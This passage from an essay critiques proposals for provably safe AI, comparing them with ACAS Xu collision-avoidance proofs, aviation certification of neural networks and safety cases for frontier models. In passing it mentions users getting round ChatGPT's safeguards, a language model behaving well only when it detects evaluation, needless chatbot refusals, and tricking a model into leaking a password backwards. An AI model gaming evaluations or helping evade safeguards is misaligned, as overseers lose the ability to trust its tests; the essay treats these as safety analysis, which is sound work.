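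Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce. They suggest training an AI system that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns little about the outside world, so that it would pose little danger. Easier proofs would help, but finding proofs is no longer the main difficulty for ACAS Xu. It has been much harder to choose the right property, describe pilots and intruders, and measure how often the assumptions fail, and a faster theorem prover does not do any of these.

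### Replies from the programme's supporters

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The ACAS Xu work supports this. Readers of Bak and Tran can see the assumption that the intruder flies straight and object to it, whereas the thousands of assumptions behind a simulated risk ratio are hidden in the encounter model. But an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and a reader who sees only the word "proved" may not look for it.

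They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must have an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way harm could occur. Bak and Tran usually found a collision much faster than they could prove safety for even a narrow range of speeds. The attacker's world model can also be accurate about a single target and wrong about everything else.

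Another reply is to use conservative models, which include more behaviour than is likely. A system that is safe under such a model is also safe under the more limited behaviour of the real world. But the more behaviour a model includes, the harder it is to prove safety. If the model allows for a pilot who first dives, a climb order takes far longer to work. If it lets the intruder do anything, every proof fails. Even when a proof still succeeds, the added caution leads to needless alerts, or to needless refusals by a chatbot.

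The most modest response is to prove properties of narrow components, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. Their specifications are short, and most of what matters happens inside the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such proofs would be worthwhile even if the more ambitious parts of the programme failed. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes verified software but does not think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

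Finally, software can monitor the assumptions while the system runs. If the world no longer matches the model, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup system with fewer assumptions. This addresses the weakness the ACAS Xu proofs share, but the monitor has to detect the problem in time. In the head-on example with 10 seconds left, the ownship must start turning within about 4.3 seconds. A monitor that waits the full 5 seconds before flagging the pilot as late would detect the failure too late to turn.

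An engineer could solve this by alerting earlier, so that the proof covers the time needed to notice a failure and start the backup. The backup must also be able to reach safety from any state in which it might take over. An aircraft's backup could turn the plane automatically, if a safe turn still exists. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which cannot just switch off their controller on the road.

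### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation authorities have begun to write rules for learned components. They restrict what a component may do instead of asking for a proof that it is safe, which is what the programme of guaranteed safety seeks.

Existing software standards assume that engineers can trace each line of code to a written requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that neural networks do not fit this assumption because their behaviour comes from data and engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. Testers also normally judge test quality by how much of a program their tests have run, but this measure becomes meaningless for a neural network, which uses all its neurons on every input, so a single test can reach 100%.

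Aviation software has an assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept learned components only at level C or lower, and only if developers trained them offline on labelled examples. Developers cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. If a wrong collision avoidance order counts as hazardous, the second most severe category, the logic belongs at level B, and EASA's initial policy would exclude a network version of ACAS Xu.

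The FAA starts with individual projects instead of a general framework. Its main example is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow it. The function is at level D and uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence required and recorded it in an approved document. Cofer works for Collins, so he knows the project closely but also has a stake in it.

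SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a common standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to their slides about the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service, at levels C and below, and leaves out information security and human factors. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

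The slides equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds at an accepted level of error. A threshold works well for common errors but would be a poor safeguard against collisions as rare as those Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu networks. The restriction to lower levels limits the damage from rare failures that a performance test would miss.

European policy is moving towards more autonomous systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and was still preparing its responses to comments in September 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until August on new technical guidance. For the first time, the guidance covers reinforcement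 learning and advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent.

Formal proof is one kind of evidence among several in this work. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a trial that used formal methods to check properties such as the stability and robustness of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground and have time to compare them with other evidence before acting, whereas a collision avoidance order leaves no time for this comparison.

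### Safety cases for frontier AI models

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Manufacturers of aviation equipment already make such cases when they depart from a standard. Dalrymple and colleagues found in 2024 that developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, relied mainly on independent testing and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers want developers to provide a quantitative safety case instead, based on tests, theory or both.

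Testing can reveal a fault but cannot show that there are no others. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 safety levels as sorting models by dangerous capability, such as how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers can use such a level to decide which precautions are necessary, but it does not give the probability that those precautions will fail.

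Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take about three million failure-free miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the estimate may stop holding if other drivers change their behaviour around such cars.

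They also suggest combining safeguards. If two components each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both components, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses. Two filters trained on similar examples of harmful text may well miss the same new kind of request, so a safety case has to show that their failures are independent.

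A general AI system, such as a language model, may also receive inputs that reveal it is being tested, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it could then behave well only during evaluation. Simulations of ACAS Xu do not have this weakness, because the networks receive the same five input variables in simulation as in flight and cannot tell the two apart. Both proofs and tests are therefore likely to provide weaker evidence for a general AI system than for ACAS Xu.

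Supporters of proof do not include among their examples a proof about how a large language model behaves in general. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds all numbers correctly. This proof covers only the extracted code. Extending it to the network would require showing that the two always agree, unless the code were used in place of the network.

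The same speaker proposes outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell drugs without them. But regulators approve drugs based on trials, so the comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds more than requiring proof.

With a large language model, even writing down what to prove is hard. "Never gives harmful advice" would need a model of what readers do with the advice and how it affects them. "Never gives advice that it believes to be harmful" avoids this, but requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a network, which Dalrymple and colleagues call difficult for systems whose inner workings nobody understands. "Never outputs this exact password" is easy to state, and a few lines of ordinary code can enforce it without any proof about the model, but a user might still get the model to spell the password backwards.
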